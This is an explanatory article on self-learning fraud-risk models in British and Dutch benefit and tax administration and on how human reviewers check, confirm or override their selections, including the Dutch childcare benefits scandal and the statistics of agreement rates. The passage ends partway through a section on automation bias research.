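# Self-learning risk models in welfare and tax administration and the human supervision of their decisions

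## How a risk model selects people and what the reviewing official is asked to do

In benefit and tax administration, a risk model is a statistical system that estimates how likely a claim or tax return is to be wrong or fraudulent. Offices run these models on incoming cases and ask officials to examine the ones that score highest. Older systems applied criteria that people wrote. Many newer models are self-learning, meaning that the office re-estimates their indicators, weights or cut-offs from past cases, continuously or at intervals. The official who examines a selected case, called the reviewer, still decides what happens to it.

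Governments rely heavily on that official. In December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, published a record of one such model. That record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes human review as "the ultimate safeguard". How much protection review provides depends on whether the reviewer can correct the model or in practice only confirms its output. Reviewers' decisions can also affect later cases, because they tend to be used to train the model.

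### Why offices select by risk

Checking everybody is possible in principle. People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance of up to their first estimated payment while they wait for it. DWP once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance. In the year to March 2025 it provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the model that now screens the requests, rejects universal checking because it is inefficient for the department and adds a step for every legitimate claimant. It also rejects doing nothing, because fraudsters target the scheme. Random checks would be fair in an obvious sense, but if few requests are fraudulent, reviewers would spend nearly all their time on honest people.

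Tax offices have the same shortage. Audit, verification and investigation take close to 30% of tax administrations' staff on average, according to *Compliance management* (2025), a chapter by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covering 58 administrations. The share of administrations using artificial intelligence, including machine learning, rose from 29.8% in 2018 to 69.0% in 2023. For 2024, the OECD reports that 64.1% used it in risk assessment and 74.4% used it to detect evasion and fraud. Fraud and evasion detection also had the highest uptake in the more recent survey behind the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026).

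People still have to examine the cases a computer selects. DWP receives alerts when the earnings of someone on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers, seem to have passed the legal limit. It investigated only around half of the available alerts in each year from 2020-21, according to *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Staff shortages at DWP delayed the discovery of overpayments.

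### Matching, fixed rules and learning

The Carer's Allowance alerts come from data matching, which links records about the same person from different sources and looks for discrepancies. The reviewer of such an alert has a specific task, which is to check the person's earnings against the limit. A discrepancy may still not indicate a problem. When the Department for Education matched more than 250,000 new apprenticeships against payroll records, it could not confirm 7% of them, and the National Audit Office found that the department was still planning the work to distinguish bad data from fraud and error.

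A fixed rule is a criterion that a person wrote, for example that any childcare claim should be checked if the provider is more than 10 kilometres from the family's home. Officials can read the rule, argue about it and change it. Until they change it, it applies to claims in March exactly as it did in January.

A self-learning model gets its thresholds from examples. The finance ministry told parliament that, in the Dutch benefits model, the estimation process found the distance beyond which errors became more common, gave most weight to the indicators that best separated correct from incorrect past applications, and dropped those that no longer predicted anything (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). DWP's advances model is a "supervised" classifier, which means that it learns from past cases with a recorded outcome, here the outcomes of earlier advance requests. The term does not refer to supervision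 by officials. DWP retrains the model when its performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities.

A match or a rule points the reviewer to something particular, but a high score means only that the claim resembles past claims that someone judged to be wrong. The reviewer then has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with this one. These methods are not sharply separated, though. HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, combines over 100 datasets to look for gaps between people's declared income and their assets or lifestyle, and the National Audit Office lists matching, network analysis and risk scoring together when it describes that work.

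### From score to appeal

The advances model is a convenient example for tracing the whole process, although DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the number of requests it scores.

When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system passes the claim data to the model in real time. The model returns a risk score, here the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is above the cut-off, the request is flagged and goes to a DWP employee before any money is paid. The median payment delay is zero days for requests that no fraud control stops.

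The cut-off depends partly on statistics and partly on staffing. The Dutch office based the number of checks on the staff it had available, so in months with fewer staff, only the highest scores reached a reviewer. Claims with the same score can therefore pass without review one month and be held for review the next.

The DWP reviewer looks at all available and relevant information and approves or declines the request. The referral carries no risk rating, and the department does not tell the reviewer that a model produced it. The department also mixes in control cases, including some requests that the model rated as low risk, to guard against confirmation bias and to find out what the model misses. A referral is therefore weaker evidence against the claimant than it would be without controls. How much weaker depends on the mix, which DWP does not publish. If controls are rare, a referral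 is still a strong hint. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, give an office good reason to hide the score.

A claimant whose request is refused can make another one, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying benefit claim. The claimant can also appeal through the ordinary route for payment decisions, since DWP has no separate process for the model. Such an appeal covers the reviewer's decision, but it is not clear that it also covers why the request was sent for review.

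Review before payment is unusual. Of the 14 public-sector uses of analytics that the National Audit Office chose as case studies, 11 were meant to find money that had already been paid out. One of them, DWP's Targeted Case Review, sent about 1.15 million Universal Credit cases between 2022-23 and 2024-25 to reviewers, who correct past payments as well as future ones. The timing of a review affects how a mistake harms the claimant. Wrongly refusing an advance leaves them short of money in the first weeks of a claim, whereas a wrong finding about past payments can leave them with a debt.

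### Selecting a case and deciding it

DWP's position is that the advances model selects which requests an official will examine but does not settle any request itself. The distinction between selecting and deciding is real, and a good deal of law depends on it, but it is less clear than it first appears.

Officials review only the requests above the cut-off, plus any below it that come up as control cases. The rest are, in DWP's words, "approved automatically". Few claimants will complain about a fast approval, but any fraud among these requests passes without a human decision, and so does any honest mistake that will later turn into a debt. Selection also affects claimants before a reviewer decides anything. In the advances scheme the effect is mild, with a median wait of one extra day for requests that the reviewer then approves. People whose claims are in order are affected much more when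 an office demands documents and holds the payment until they arrive.

A reviewer may simply follow the model's flag. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs the decision. The EDPS therefore recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were operating autonomously and design its oversight accordingly. This is design advice, and the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation.

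### Meaningful and effective oversight

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight is *meaningful* when this involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a procedural or symbolic step. It is *effective* when it demonstrably improves results, with less harm, fairer treatment, and decisions that are sounder, more reliable and easier to hold someone accountable for. The two definitions overlap considerably, but *meaningful* puts more weight on what the person is able to do and *effective* on the results.

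Meaningful human intervention in a flagged claim is review by a person who has the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. An official who approves the model's output without an examination that could change the result is rubber-stamping. The official must have a real possibility of overriding the model, which means making a decision that departs from what it indicated.

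The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The operator must have a way to intervene in the system, have the information needed to evaluate its output, be free to overrule it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks. The EDPS illustrates the last condition with an example about management, the Australian Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff had the formal power to check the resulting debt notices, but many, working under targets that rewarded volume, processed them without proper review. As the EDPS describes it, nothing in the scheme depended on a learning model, so the problem can arise without one.

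DWP's blind referrals are hard to reconcile with the condition about information, because a reviewer who does not know that a model was involved cannot evaluate its output. The reviewer can still evaluate the claim, and hiding the score may well make that judgement more independent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data and intervenes by recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the model. According to the paper, intervening at either level requires enough understanding to see that something needs doing and enough control to do it. The DWP reviewer has both for the individual request, while the analysts who study reviewers' decisions in bulk have both for the model.

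There is some evidence that checking decisions in bulk works. The DWP fairness assessment compared how often the model flagged each age group with how often reviewers then refused the request. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flagged requests were 0.58 times as likely to be refused. For claimants aged 66 and over, flags were 49 times as likely and refusals of flagged requests 0.23 times as likely, although this group made up 0.1% of the data. The department concluded that the model was working less well than it should for these ages and undertook to retrain it. The reviewers had never seen a score, and their combined decisions exposed the fault only because they were willing to approve flagged requests.

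### Precision and base rates

A worked example shows how much rides on the reviewer. All its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 are wrong, a base rate of 5%. Staff can review 1,000 claims. If they chose these at random, they would expect to find about 50 wrong ones. If they instead reviewed 1,000 claims flagged by a risk model with a precision of 30%, meaning that 30% of flagged claims are wrong, 300 would be wrong, six times as many as in the random selection, and 700 would be correct.

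Most of the people under review have therefore made a correct claim, even though the model is good. It flags fewer than one in a hundred correct claims, but correct claims outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so it still flags 700 of the 95,000. The model also leaves 4,700 wrong claims unreviewed. Most of these would be missed under any model, because only 1,000 reviews are available.

Suppose the reviewers then catch 90% of the wrong claims in front of them, which is 270. The outcome for the 700 correct claimants depends on the false confirmation rate, the share of flagged but correct cases that reviewers treat as wrong.

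| Per 1,000 flagged claims | False confirmation rate 5% | False confirmation rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 270 | 270 |
| Correct claimants penalised | 35 | 280 |
| All penalties | 305 | 550 |
| Share of penalties that fall on correct claimants | 11% | 51% |

The model and the number of wrong claims caught are the same in both columns, but in the second column about half of all penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong. An office that measured success by the number of penalties would prefer the second set of reviewers. The National Audit Office advises offices to maximise net return by adjusting staff numbers, staff productivity and the tool's two kinds of error. This is a more careful measure, but it treats a flagged correct claim as a case that staff need not have reviewed. It can therefore miss the effect on the claimant, who faces a delay and, in the second column,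 a two-in-five chance of a penalty.

Real offices seldom know all of these quantities. DWP puts fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 between £0 and £60 million, or 0% to 7.5% of the money advanced. Its top civil servant told a parliamentary committee by letter that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests and infers the level from wider fraud statistics (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Schofield added that over three years officials had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model rated high risk, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents showing that the model scores almost a million requests a year (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). If it scored that many in each of the three years, about one scored request in 400 was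 flagged and then refused. The model's precision remains unknown without the number of flags.

DWP does report that reviewers confirm fraud in high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as in a stratified random sample. It describes this sample as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". Presumably this means that the department draws the same fraction from both groups, so the comparison is roughly with an average request. It cannot mean that each group makes up half the sample, because the ratio could then be at most 2. The ratio is decent evidence that the model does better than chance, but it is compatible with a precision of 6% or of 60%.

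### What an agreement rate can show

DWP's "true discovery rate" is meant to measure precision, the share of flags that were right, but it counts a flag as right whenever the reviewer refuses the payment. Strictly speaking, that makes it an agreement rate, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, and it can differ greatly from precision.

The relation between them is simple. Let p be precision, h the share of wrong cases that reviewers confirm as wrong, and f the false confirmation rate. Out of all flags, a fraction p are on wrong claims, and reviewers confirm a share h of those. The remaining 1 − p are on correct claims, and reviewers confirm a share f of those. Adding the two parts gives

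agreement rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f

In the example above, p is 0.30 and h is 0.90. With f at 0.05, the agreement rate is 0.27 + 0.035, or 30.5%, which happens to be close to the true precision. With f at 0.40, it is 0.27 + 0.28, or 55%. An office that read agreement as precision would conclude that the model's precision had nearly doubled, when only its reviewers had changed, by becoming careless.

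High agreement rates are just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which reports the figure, says that it may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. The formula makes it possible to be more definite about why such a number settles so little. Here are two imaginary offices, again with illustrative values:

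- In the first, p is 0.90 and both h and f are 0.95. The agreement rate is 0.855 + 0.095 = 95%.
- In the second, p is 0.95, h is 0.99 and f is 0.10. The agreement rate is 0.9405 + 0.005 = 94.55%, again about 95%.

Reviewers in the first office confirm 95% of flags, whether the claim is wrong or correct. Out of every 1,000 flags, they penalise 95 of the 100 correct claimants. Because h and f are equal, p drops out of the formula, and the agreement rate would stay at 95% even if the model flagged people at random. The second office has careful reviewers and a slightly better model, and it penalises 5 of its 50 correct claimants.

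A single confirmation rate cannot determine three unknowns, so an office needs more data, some of which can come from control cases. Suppose both offices add randomly chosen claims to the queue, 5% of which are wrong, and reviewers cannot tell them from flagged ones. The office that rubber-stamps flags confirms 95% of these claims too, while the careful reviewers confirm 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 14%. This difference distinguishes the two offices, but the 14% rate does not show how many control claims were wrong, because it comes from the same reviewers' verdicts. To estimate h and f separately, someone has to determine whether the claims in a sample were wrong without relying on the first reviewer's answer.

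## The Dutch benefits model, from score to decision

Between April 2013 and November 2019, Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch agency that pays income-dependent benefits, used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit its staff would check by hand. The public record on this model is much fuller than the one on DWP's advances model, largely because parliament insisted. In October 2021 Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* accused the agency of discriminating through the model. Members of parliament asked to see the model, and a month later the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry responsible for the agency, sent them a long explanation with more than seventy documents attached. In December 2024 the agency published *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study of 2,400 case files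 that examined what happened to people after the model had selected them.

The model played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the agency wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made them repay thousands of euros. The records only partly show how much of that harm came from the model.

### The monthly run

The Netherlands pays these benefits in advance. Claimants report their income, rent or hours of childcare, and the agency pays a provisional amount every month. After the year ends, it settles the final entitlement and reclaims any excess. The agency used the model only at the provisional stage. Its director told investigators that it aimed to catch mistakes early, so that people would not face a large repayment later.

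Once a month the agency's computer system drafted a decision for each claimant from the data it held at the time. Before finalizing the drafts for the two benefits, the agency added data that the indicators needed, such as the number of people registered at the claimant's address, and ran all of these drafts through the model. The model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, so reviewers worked on the small share with the highest scores.

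The model used several dozen indicators. For rent benefit, they included the rent, the floor area, the other residents, the claimant's income and benefit debts, and whether the claim was backdated. For childcare benefit, they included the type of care, the distance from home, the parent's income and debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the number and ages of the children. The ministry highlighted that the parent's own contribution to the childcare costs often weighed heavily, because reviewers had found more mistakes among parents who paid little. The benefit covers more of the costs for low-income households, so this indicator partly measured income a second time.

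The agency said that in principle it reviewed every application scoring above 0.8, then used any remaining staff time for the next highest. One employee said that reviewers simply received the top 100. That cannot have been the rule throughout, since the totals the agency later published average about 325 childcare applications and 835 rent applications a month. A second automatic filter then removed cases in which a check would have interfered with something else, such as an open objection.

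The agency stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. Management shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The agency had not adequately described the privacy risks in an impact assessment. It adopted an assessment in March 2021.

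### Whom it selected

Ministerie van Financiën (2022) compared the roughly 79,000 people whom officials had reviewed after selection between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those reviewed. An earlier analysis of the 1,000 highest childcare scores had found the same pattern in more detail: city addresses, household incomes under €20,000, no partner, several children in care for many hours, and a long distance between home and childcare. The ministry attributed this partly to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but did not rule out bias.

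One of the model's indicators recorded whether the claimant was Dutch, with dual nationals counted as Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the risk score. The indicator's weight declined over the years, and the agency dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The Dutch data protection authority investigated its use for childcare benefit and concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020) that the indicator was unlawful, because a less intrusive use of data would have been enough, and discriminatory, because the agency had no objective justification for the distinction. In December 2021 the authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million, of which €1 million was for the indicator and the rest for other uses of nationality.

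The ministry later found a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of the claimant's citizen service number. According to the agency's impact assessment, the indicator was meant to determine how long somebody had been in the country.

According to the ministry's analysis, a selected person who had scored differently on one characteristic would probably still have ended up in the highest group. This counts against the idea that nationality alone got people selected. It also means that deleting the nationality indicator would have changed little for a recently arrived single parent on a low income, because the other indicators picked out much the same people. Reviewers were poorly placed to notice any of this, because someone who handles one file at a time cannot tell that single parents are over-represented in the queue.

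### What selection did to payments

According to Amnesty, the agency suspended the benefits of the parents whom the model selected, but the Ministerie van Financiën gave a different account in its 2021 letter. It said that new applicants received nothing until the reviewer had finished, which sometimes took several months and could get them into financial difficulty. Existing recipients who had reported a change continued to receive the old amount, while the agency held back the increase they had asked for.

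The agency repeated this distinction in 2024. The ministry had been less careful in April 2022. In wording closer to Amnesty's, it wrote that selection meant, in short, that payment was postponed until an official had dealt with the case.

The more detailed version is probably right about the moment of selection. It also fits what the tax authority, which then included the agency, had told the data protection authority about delays to the "new" amount. But it omits that the agency could later stop a running benefit if a reviewer asked for documents and judged the reply incomplete. In some work processes, the agency stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded the claimant to reply, although the law allowed this only after the deadline in the reminder had passed. A parent who received that letter lost the benefit before anyone had established that the claim was wrong, and could fairly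 call this a suspension. The ministry gives no count of such cases.

### What reviewers saw, and what they asked for

According to the ministry, reviewers knew neither the score nor why they had been given a file. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also concluded that they did not know why, relying mainly on written statements from the tax authority. Reviewers checked the application against the legal requirements and decided on that basis.

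The files went to teams for intensive supervision, so a file's arrival there still suggested to reviewers that something about it stood out. Reviewers also judged randomly chosen applications over the years, but the ministry does not describe mixing these into the same queue, the way DWP does with its control cases. The data protection authority found that staff looked at the applicant's nationality in the case system during manual review, because the right to benefit depends partly on lawful residence. The 2024 study found no mention of nationality in any of its 2,400 files, and the agency concluded that nationality had played no role in the handling. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer can notice an applicant's nationality on a screen without writing it down.

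Reviewers had to check the whole application because nobody told them what to look for. When they thought something was wrong, they asked the claimant for documents. By the ministry's own account, if the claimant did not send them or the agency failed to record them properly, the agency wrongly corrected the benefit. It also lost evidence and sometimes took a long time to handle a case.

Until the end of 2019 the agency applied the law strictly. A reviewer could stop and reclaim a parent's childcare benefit because some information was missing or because the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The penalty depended little on how serious the fault was. The ministry conceded that checks meant to prevent large repayments had often caused them.

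The case files suggest that paperwork was often the problem. Dienst Toeslagen examined 100 childcare files in which the model had selected the parent and the reviewer had then stopped the benefit. The agency had asked for information in 92 of them, and received a complete reply in 2 and an incomplete reply or none in 88. The figures for rent benefit are similar, with 93 requests and 7 complete replies. By contrast, in the childcare files where the benefit stayed the same or went up, 92 of the 117 people asked had replied in full.

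Some people who did not reply must have known their claim would fail a check. Others may have moved, misunderstood the letter or sent papers that the agency lost. In all these cases, a stopped benefit looks the same in the data.

### Why 60 to 70% is not the model's precision

Over the whole period the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. This percentage is a kind of agreement rate, because reviewers could decide against a claimant without finding that the claim was wrong. If it measured precision, it would look respectable for a risk model, since a random selection would presumably have turned up far fewer errors.

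The formula for the agreement rate shows how much this could matter. If 65% of flags ended in a cut and reviewers cut 95% of the claims that were wrong, the model's precision depends on how many correct claims they also cut. If they cut 5% of the correct claims, precision would be about 67%. If they cut half of them, because half of those claimants failed to produce some document, precision would be about 33%. The 5% and 50% rates are hypothetical, and the published outcomes are consistent with either.

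Counting only benefit cuts also creates a smaller error in the other direction. The model looked for incorrect applications, including those in which the claimant had asked for too little. Reviewers raised some benefits, but the count treats those flags as misses. An incorrect application is also not necessarily fraud. The parliamentary committee that investigated Dutch anti-fraud policy concluded in 2024 that the agency had confused the two when using the model.

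The best check would be to compare the selected applications with the randomly chosen ones. Reviewers judged both, but the ministry's letters do not include the results for the random group.

Claimants started 3,700 objection procedures and 334 appeals. Objections followed about 4% of selections, or roughly 6% of the cuts. The other 94% of cuts were not necessarily sound, because objecting takes time and confidence, and the model selected people who were likely to be short of both. Those who did contest a decision often won. Among the 1,200 model-selected files in the 2024 study, 102 people objected or asked for a revision, and the agency agreed with 65 of them.

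### The study of 2,400 files

The agency designed its study to answer the narrower question of whether reviewers treated people more harshly after the model had selected them than after another kind of check. It drew 1,200 files from the model's selections and 1,200 from two other streams of work, half for each benefit. It used equal numbers per year so that changes in the guidelines would affect both groups alike.

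For childcare benefit, the comparison files came from a stream called "high benefit, high risk", which selected people because they received large amounts. For rent benefit, they came from people whom a reviewer had marked for future manual treatment during an earlier check. Staff who had never handled the model's cases went through the files and recorded each step, from the first letter to any appeal. Two outside professors, the psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, supervised and validated the work.

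The childcare results were as follows.

| Childcare benefit, 600 files in each group | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| Reply incomplete or missing | 221 | 197 |
| Agency then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Agency telephoned the claimant or a third party | 96 | 77 |
| Reviewer added the "treat differently" mark | 233 | 186 |
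| Claimant objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Agency agreed with the claimant | 46 | 51 |

The model's group did slightly better on several of these measures, but reminders were rare in both groups. The law required the agency to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, yet it sent one in only about a third of the model's cases with an incomplete reply and in 7% of the others.

The largest difference to the disadvantage of the model's group was in the "treat differently" mark (*afwijkend behandelen*). Reviewers could attach it to a claimant after a check, and every new application or change by that person then went to manual review, regardless of the model's score. One purpose was to stop people from undoing the outcome by reporting another change. The guidelines did not settle when to use the mark, so reviewers decided for themselves. The gap between 233 and 186 is nearly three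 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the selection caused it. In the model's childcare files, reviewers added the mark in 91 of the 100 cases where they stopped the benefit, but in only 10 of the 200 where it stayed the same or went up. In the comparison files the numbers were 51 and 47. Reviewers of the model's cases therefore seem to have reacted to what they found or had not received. The mark also seldom had much effect, and the agency asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases. Still, it turned one unanswered letter into a lasting reason for suspicion, entered by a human and no longer dependent on any score.

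The agency reported finding no indication of harsher treatment after selection by the model. That seems fair as a statement about procedure in childcare cases. The rent half of the study supports very little, because its comparison group turned out to be unsuitable. The agency had checked the people in that group shortly before and often still had their papers, so it asked only 12 of the 600 for information.

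A less obvious limit of the design is that the agency drew its files by outcome. For each side of the comparison, it took 100 each from benefits that reviewers had stopped, cut by more than the average, cut by less, left alone or raised, plus 100 from recognised victims of the scandal. The study can therefore show whether two people whose benefits were stopped had received the same letters, but not whether reviewers were more likely to stop benefits that the model had selected, which is surely part of harsh treatment.

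No one reassessed the decisions either. The agency said this was because the rules and the available information might have changed since, and it explicitly took no position on whether the model had selected people rightly. It also left out the most serious label it could give a claimant, "intent or gross negligence", because the data were in another system. People with this label could lose the right to a personal repayment plan. An earlier analysis had found the label on 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, or about 12%, but nobody had the figure for the comparison group.

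Van Baaren and Van der Heijden stood by the report and cautioned that the agency might have been needlessly harsh in all the groups. They advised the agency to study what harshness consists of and what drives it, including the mix of correct and incorrect applications that a reviewer sees.

### Where the scores went

The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in December 2021 that the agency had not used the model in its internal investigations of organised fraud. It corrected this statement four months later. The agency's screening team, which assessed tips about possible abuse, had added the risk score to its assessments. It could pass that information to the people running the fraud investigations, to the fraud teams and to manual review in intensive supervision. The agency had also used scores to choose addresses for joint inspection projects with other authorities, and in its own inquiries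 into cases that had come up in work against terrorist financing.

This weakens the claim that reviewers worked blind. The screening team could send scores to the same intensive supervision teams that handled the model's monthly selections. The ministry's statement may still be accurate for the monthly run, but some members of those teams could have received a score together with a tip about abuse, which is worse than receiving a score alone.

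The score also lost its original meaning in those other settings. The agency had trained the model to estimate whether an application contained a mistake, but a fraud investigator who reads 0.9 next to a name is likely to take it as a measure of the person's honesty.

The extent of this wider use is disputed. The ministry commissioned an investigation from the accountancy firm PwC, which reported in 2023. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, PwC found that the use of scores in joint projects had not directly led to corrections or stopped benefits. Ministerie van Financiën (2025) also cites PwC as finding no indication that the scores were shared externally or used "structurally" outside the agency's normal internal supervision. This finding is compatible with the 2022 letter if the wider uses were incidental or stayed inside the agency, but it is a milder description of facts that the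 ministry had earlier called worrying.

### The model and the wider scandal

Much of what made the benefits scandal notorious did not depend on the model. A team set up in 2013 to pursue organisers of fraud investigated childcare organisations and, through them, their customers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found separately that the agency had used nationality in this work. For example, the agency counted applications by nationality every month, and in two investigations it retrieved all applicants with a particular nationality. An official had to type those queries. The agency applied the strict reading of the law to every parent it checked, however it had found them.

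By January 2024, the organisation that compensates victims of the scandal had recognised about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected. By the spring of 2025, it had recognised some 42,000 parents in all. The dates differ, but it seems safe to say that the model had never selected most of the victims.

The 2024 study contains a more direct comparison. Excluding files the agency had chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, 146 of 500 childcare claimants selected by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 selected for a high benefit. Because of how the agency drew the files, these are not rates for all claimants, but they suggest that once a parent was under review, how they had been selected made little difference to whether they became a victim.

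The model's role was to select people for review, and it disproportionately selected those who were poor, single or foreign. They then faced a procedure that could ruin a household over a missing document. Even if such a procedure is equally harsh for everyone under review, treatment is unequal if some groups are reviewed far more often.

### The question of compensation

Amnesty had recommended redress for the people the model had discriminated against, and in 2022 the ministry promised to examine the idea. In February 2025, officials asked the state secretary for her view in an internal note, which the ministry later released with the *Tekenversie Stand van zakenbrief Dienst Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). As a precedent, they mentioned the compensation that the tax authority had arranged over its use of the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a register of fraud signals that it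 switched off in 2020 after failures to comply with the GDPR.

The state secretary decided against it, and in July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that it saw no reason for further measures. The ministry cited the PwC report, the impossibility of isolating nationality's effect on a score, and the finding that reviewers had been no harsher than in other checks.

One objection to this reasoning is that the data protection authority complained about the selection, on which the 2024 study took no view. The agency had also written that the study's results should be weighed together with all the earlier reports. The ministry explains that one indicator cannot be isolated because the agency never recorded how much each indicator contributed to a score. The case for paying nothing therefore rests partly on a gap in the agency's own records. However, a payment for selection alone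 would also go to people whose application passed review without a cut, and it is hard to say what they are owed beyond an acknowledgement.

Parents can still receive compensation as victims of the scandal, including for what happened in a review that the model had triggered. Litigation continues over the label "intent or gross negligence", under which some parents suspect the agency's systems wrongly list them. In an interim ruling on 25 November 2026, the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court in such cases, ordered the agency to disclose more information in cases where it has refused these parents payment (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026). The agency has meanwhile started using another selection model for rent benefit (Dienst Toeslagen, *Ingebruikname van het selectiemodel IGB-Huur*,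 2025).

### Whether anyone was supervising the model

Amnesty described the model as a black box without meaningful human oversight, and pointed out that the official reviewing a flagged parent received no information about why the parent's score was high. In nearly every letter, the ministry answers that the model never decided anything, because an official always did. Amnesty and the ministry agree that the official did not know the reason for the score, but disagree about what this implies.

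A good deal of evidence supports the ministry's position on individual cases. Reviewers had not seen the risk score, so they could not simply follow it. They left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 30 to 40% of the selected applications, which is evidence against rubber-stamping. In the childcare files, they worked in much the same way as their colleagues did with people who had not been selected by a risk score.

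Amnesty's criticism of the model as a whole is better supported. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the agency had evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the proceeds, but had not reflected enough on its purpose and its output as a whole. Someone began that work in 2018, but the agency did not take it up until the end of 2019, when an advisory committee was asking questions and the model had stopped running. For more than six years, then, the people who saw individual claimants knew nothing about the scores, while those who did know did not look closely at who the claimants were.

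Hiding the score had some merit, because a reviewer who sees 0.95 may be convinced from the start that something is wrong and keep asking for documents until they find an error. Without the number, an application at 0.95 and one at 0.75 get the same examination, and nobody can write "high risk" in a file as though it were a finding.

It also had drawbacks. Reviewers could not check the specific factor that had raised the score, so they checked everything, and under strict rules each additional document was another way for the claimant to fail. They could not tell parents why the agency had selected them, so parents could not respond to the reason. Nor could reviewers object to a bad reason. An official who saw "not Dutch" on a list of grounds for selection might have questioned its relevance to childcare. The ministry later accepted part of this, writing that data specialists need a proper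 exchange with the staff who do the checks. When it tested a replacement in 2021, it told reviewers why each case had been selected.

The score and the reason for it are separate, though, and the agency withheld both from the reviewer. It could have withheld only the score and told the reviewer that the distance between the home and the childcare looked unusual. That would have narrowed the check to one question, which the parent could perhaps have answered by telephone. A stated reason can also prejudice a reviewer, but the reviewer can at least check it and find it false.

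## Why reviewers defer to a score, and when they do not

In its monthly run, the Dutch agency did not show reviewers the score or the reason for it, so its files cannot show how reviewers respond to a score. Experimenters can test this by giving the same cases to two randomly chosen groups and showing the score to only one. They usually also know the right answer to each case, which an office rarely does. In some of these experiments people followed bad advice, in others they ignored good advice, and sometimes the same people did both.

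The best recent evidence that caseworkers can use a score well comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which an algorithm supported workers while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers moved investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills also calculated that workers with the algorithm would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone.

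Those workers presumably had information about a report that the model lacked, such as what the caller had said. They were also choosing whom to investigate, whereas a benefit reviewer decides whether a claim the model has already flagged is wrong, which makes it easier to treat the flag itself as evidence.

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, while algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, leads to under-reliance.

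### Errors of commission and errors of omission

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits and control rooms. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Everyone had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed some of its wrong recommendations even though the instruments contradicted them.

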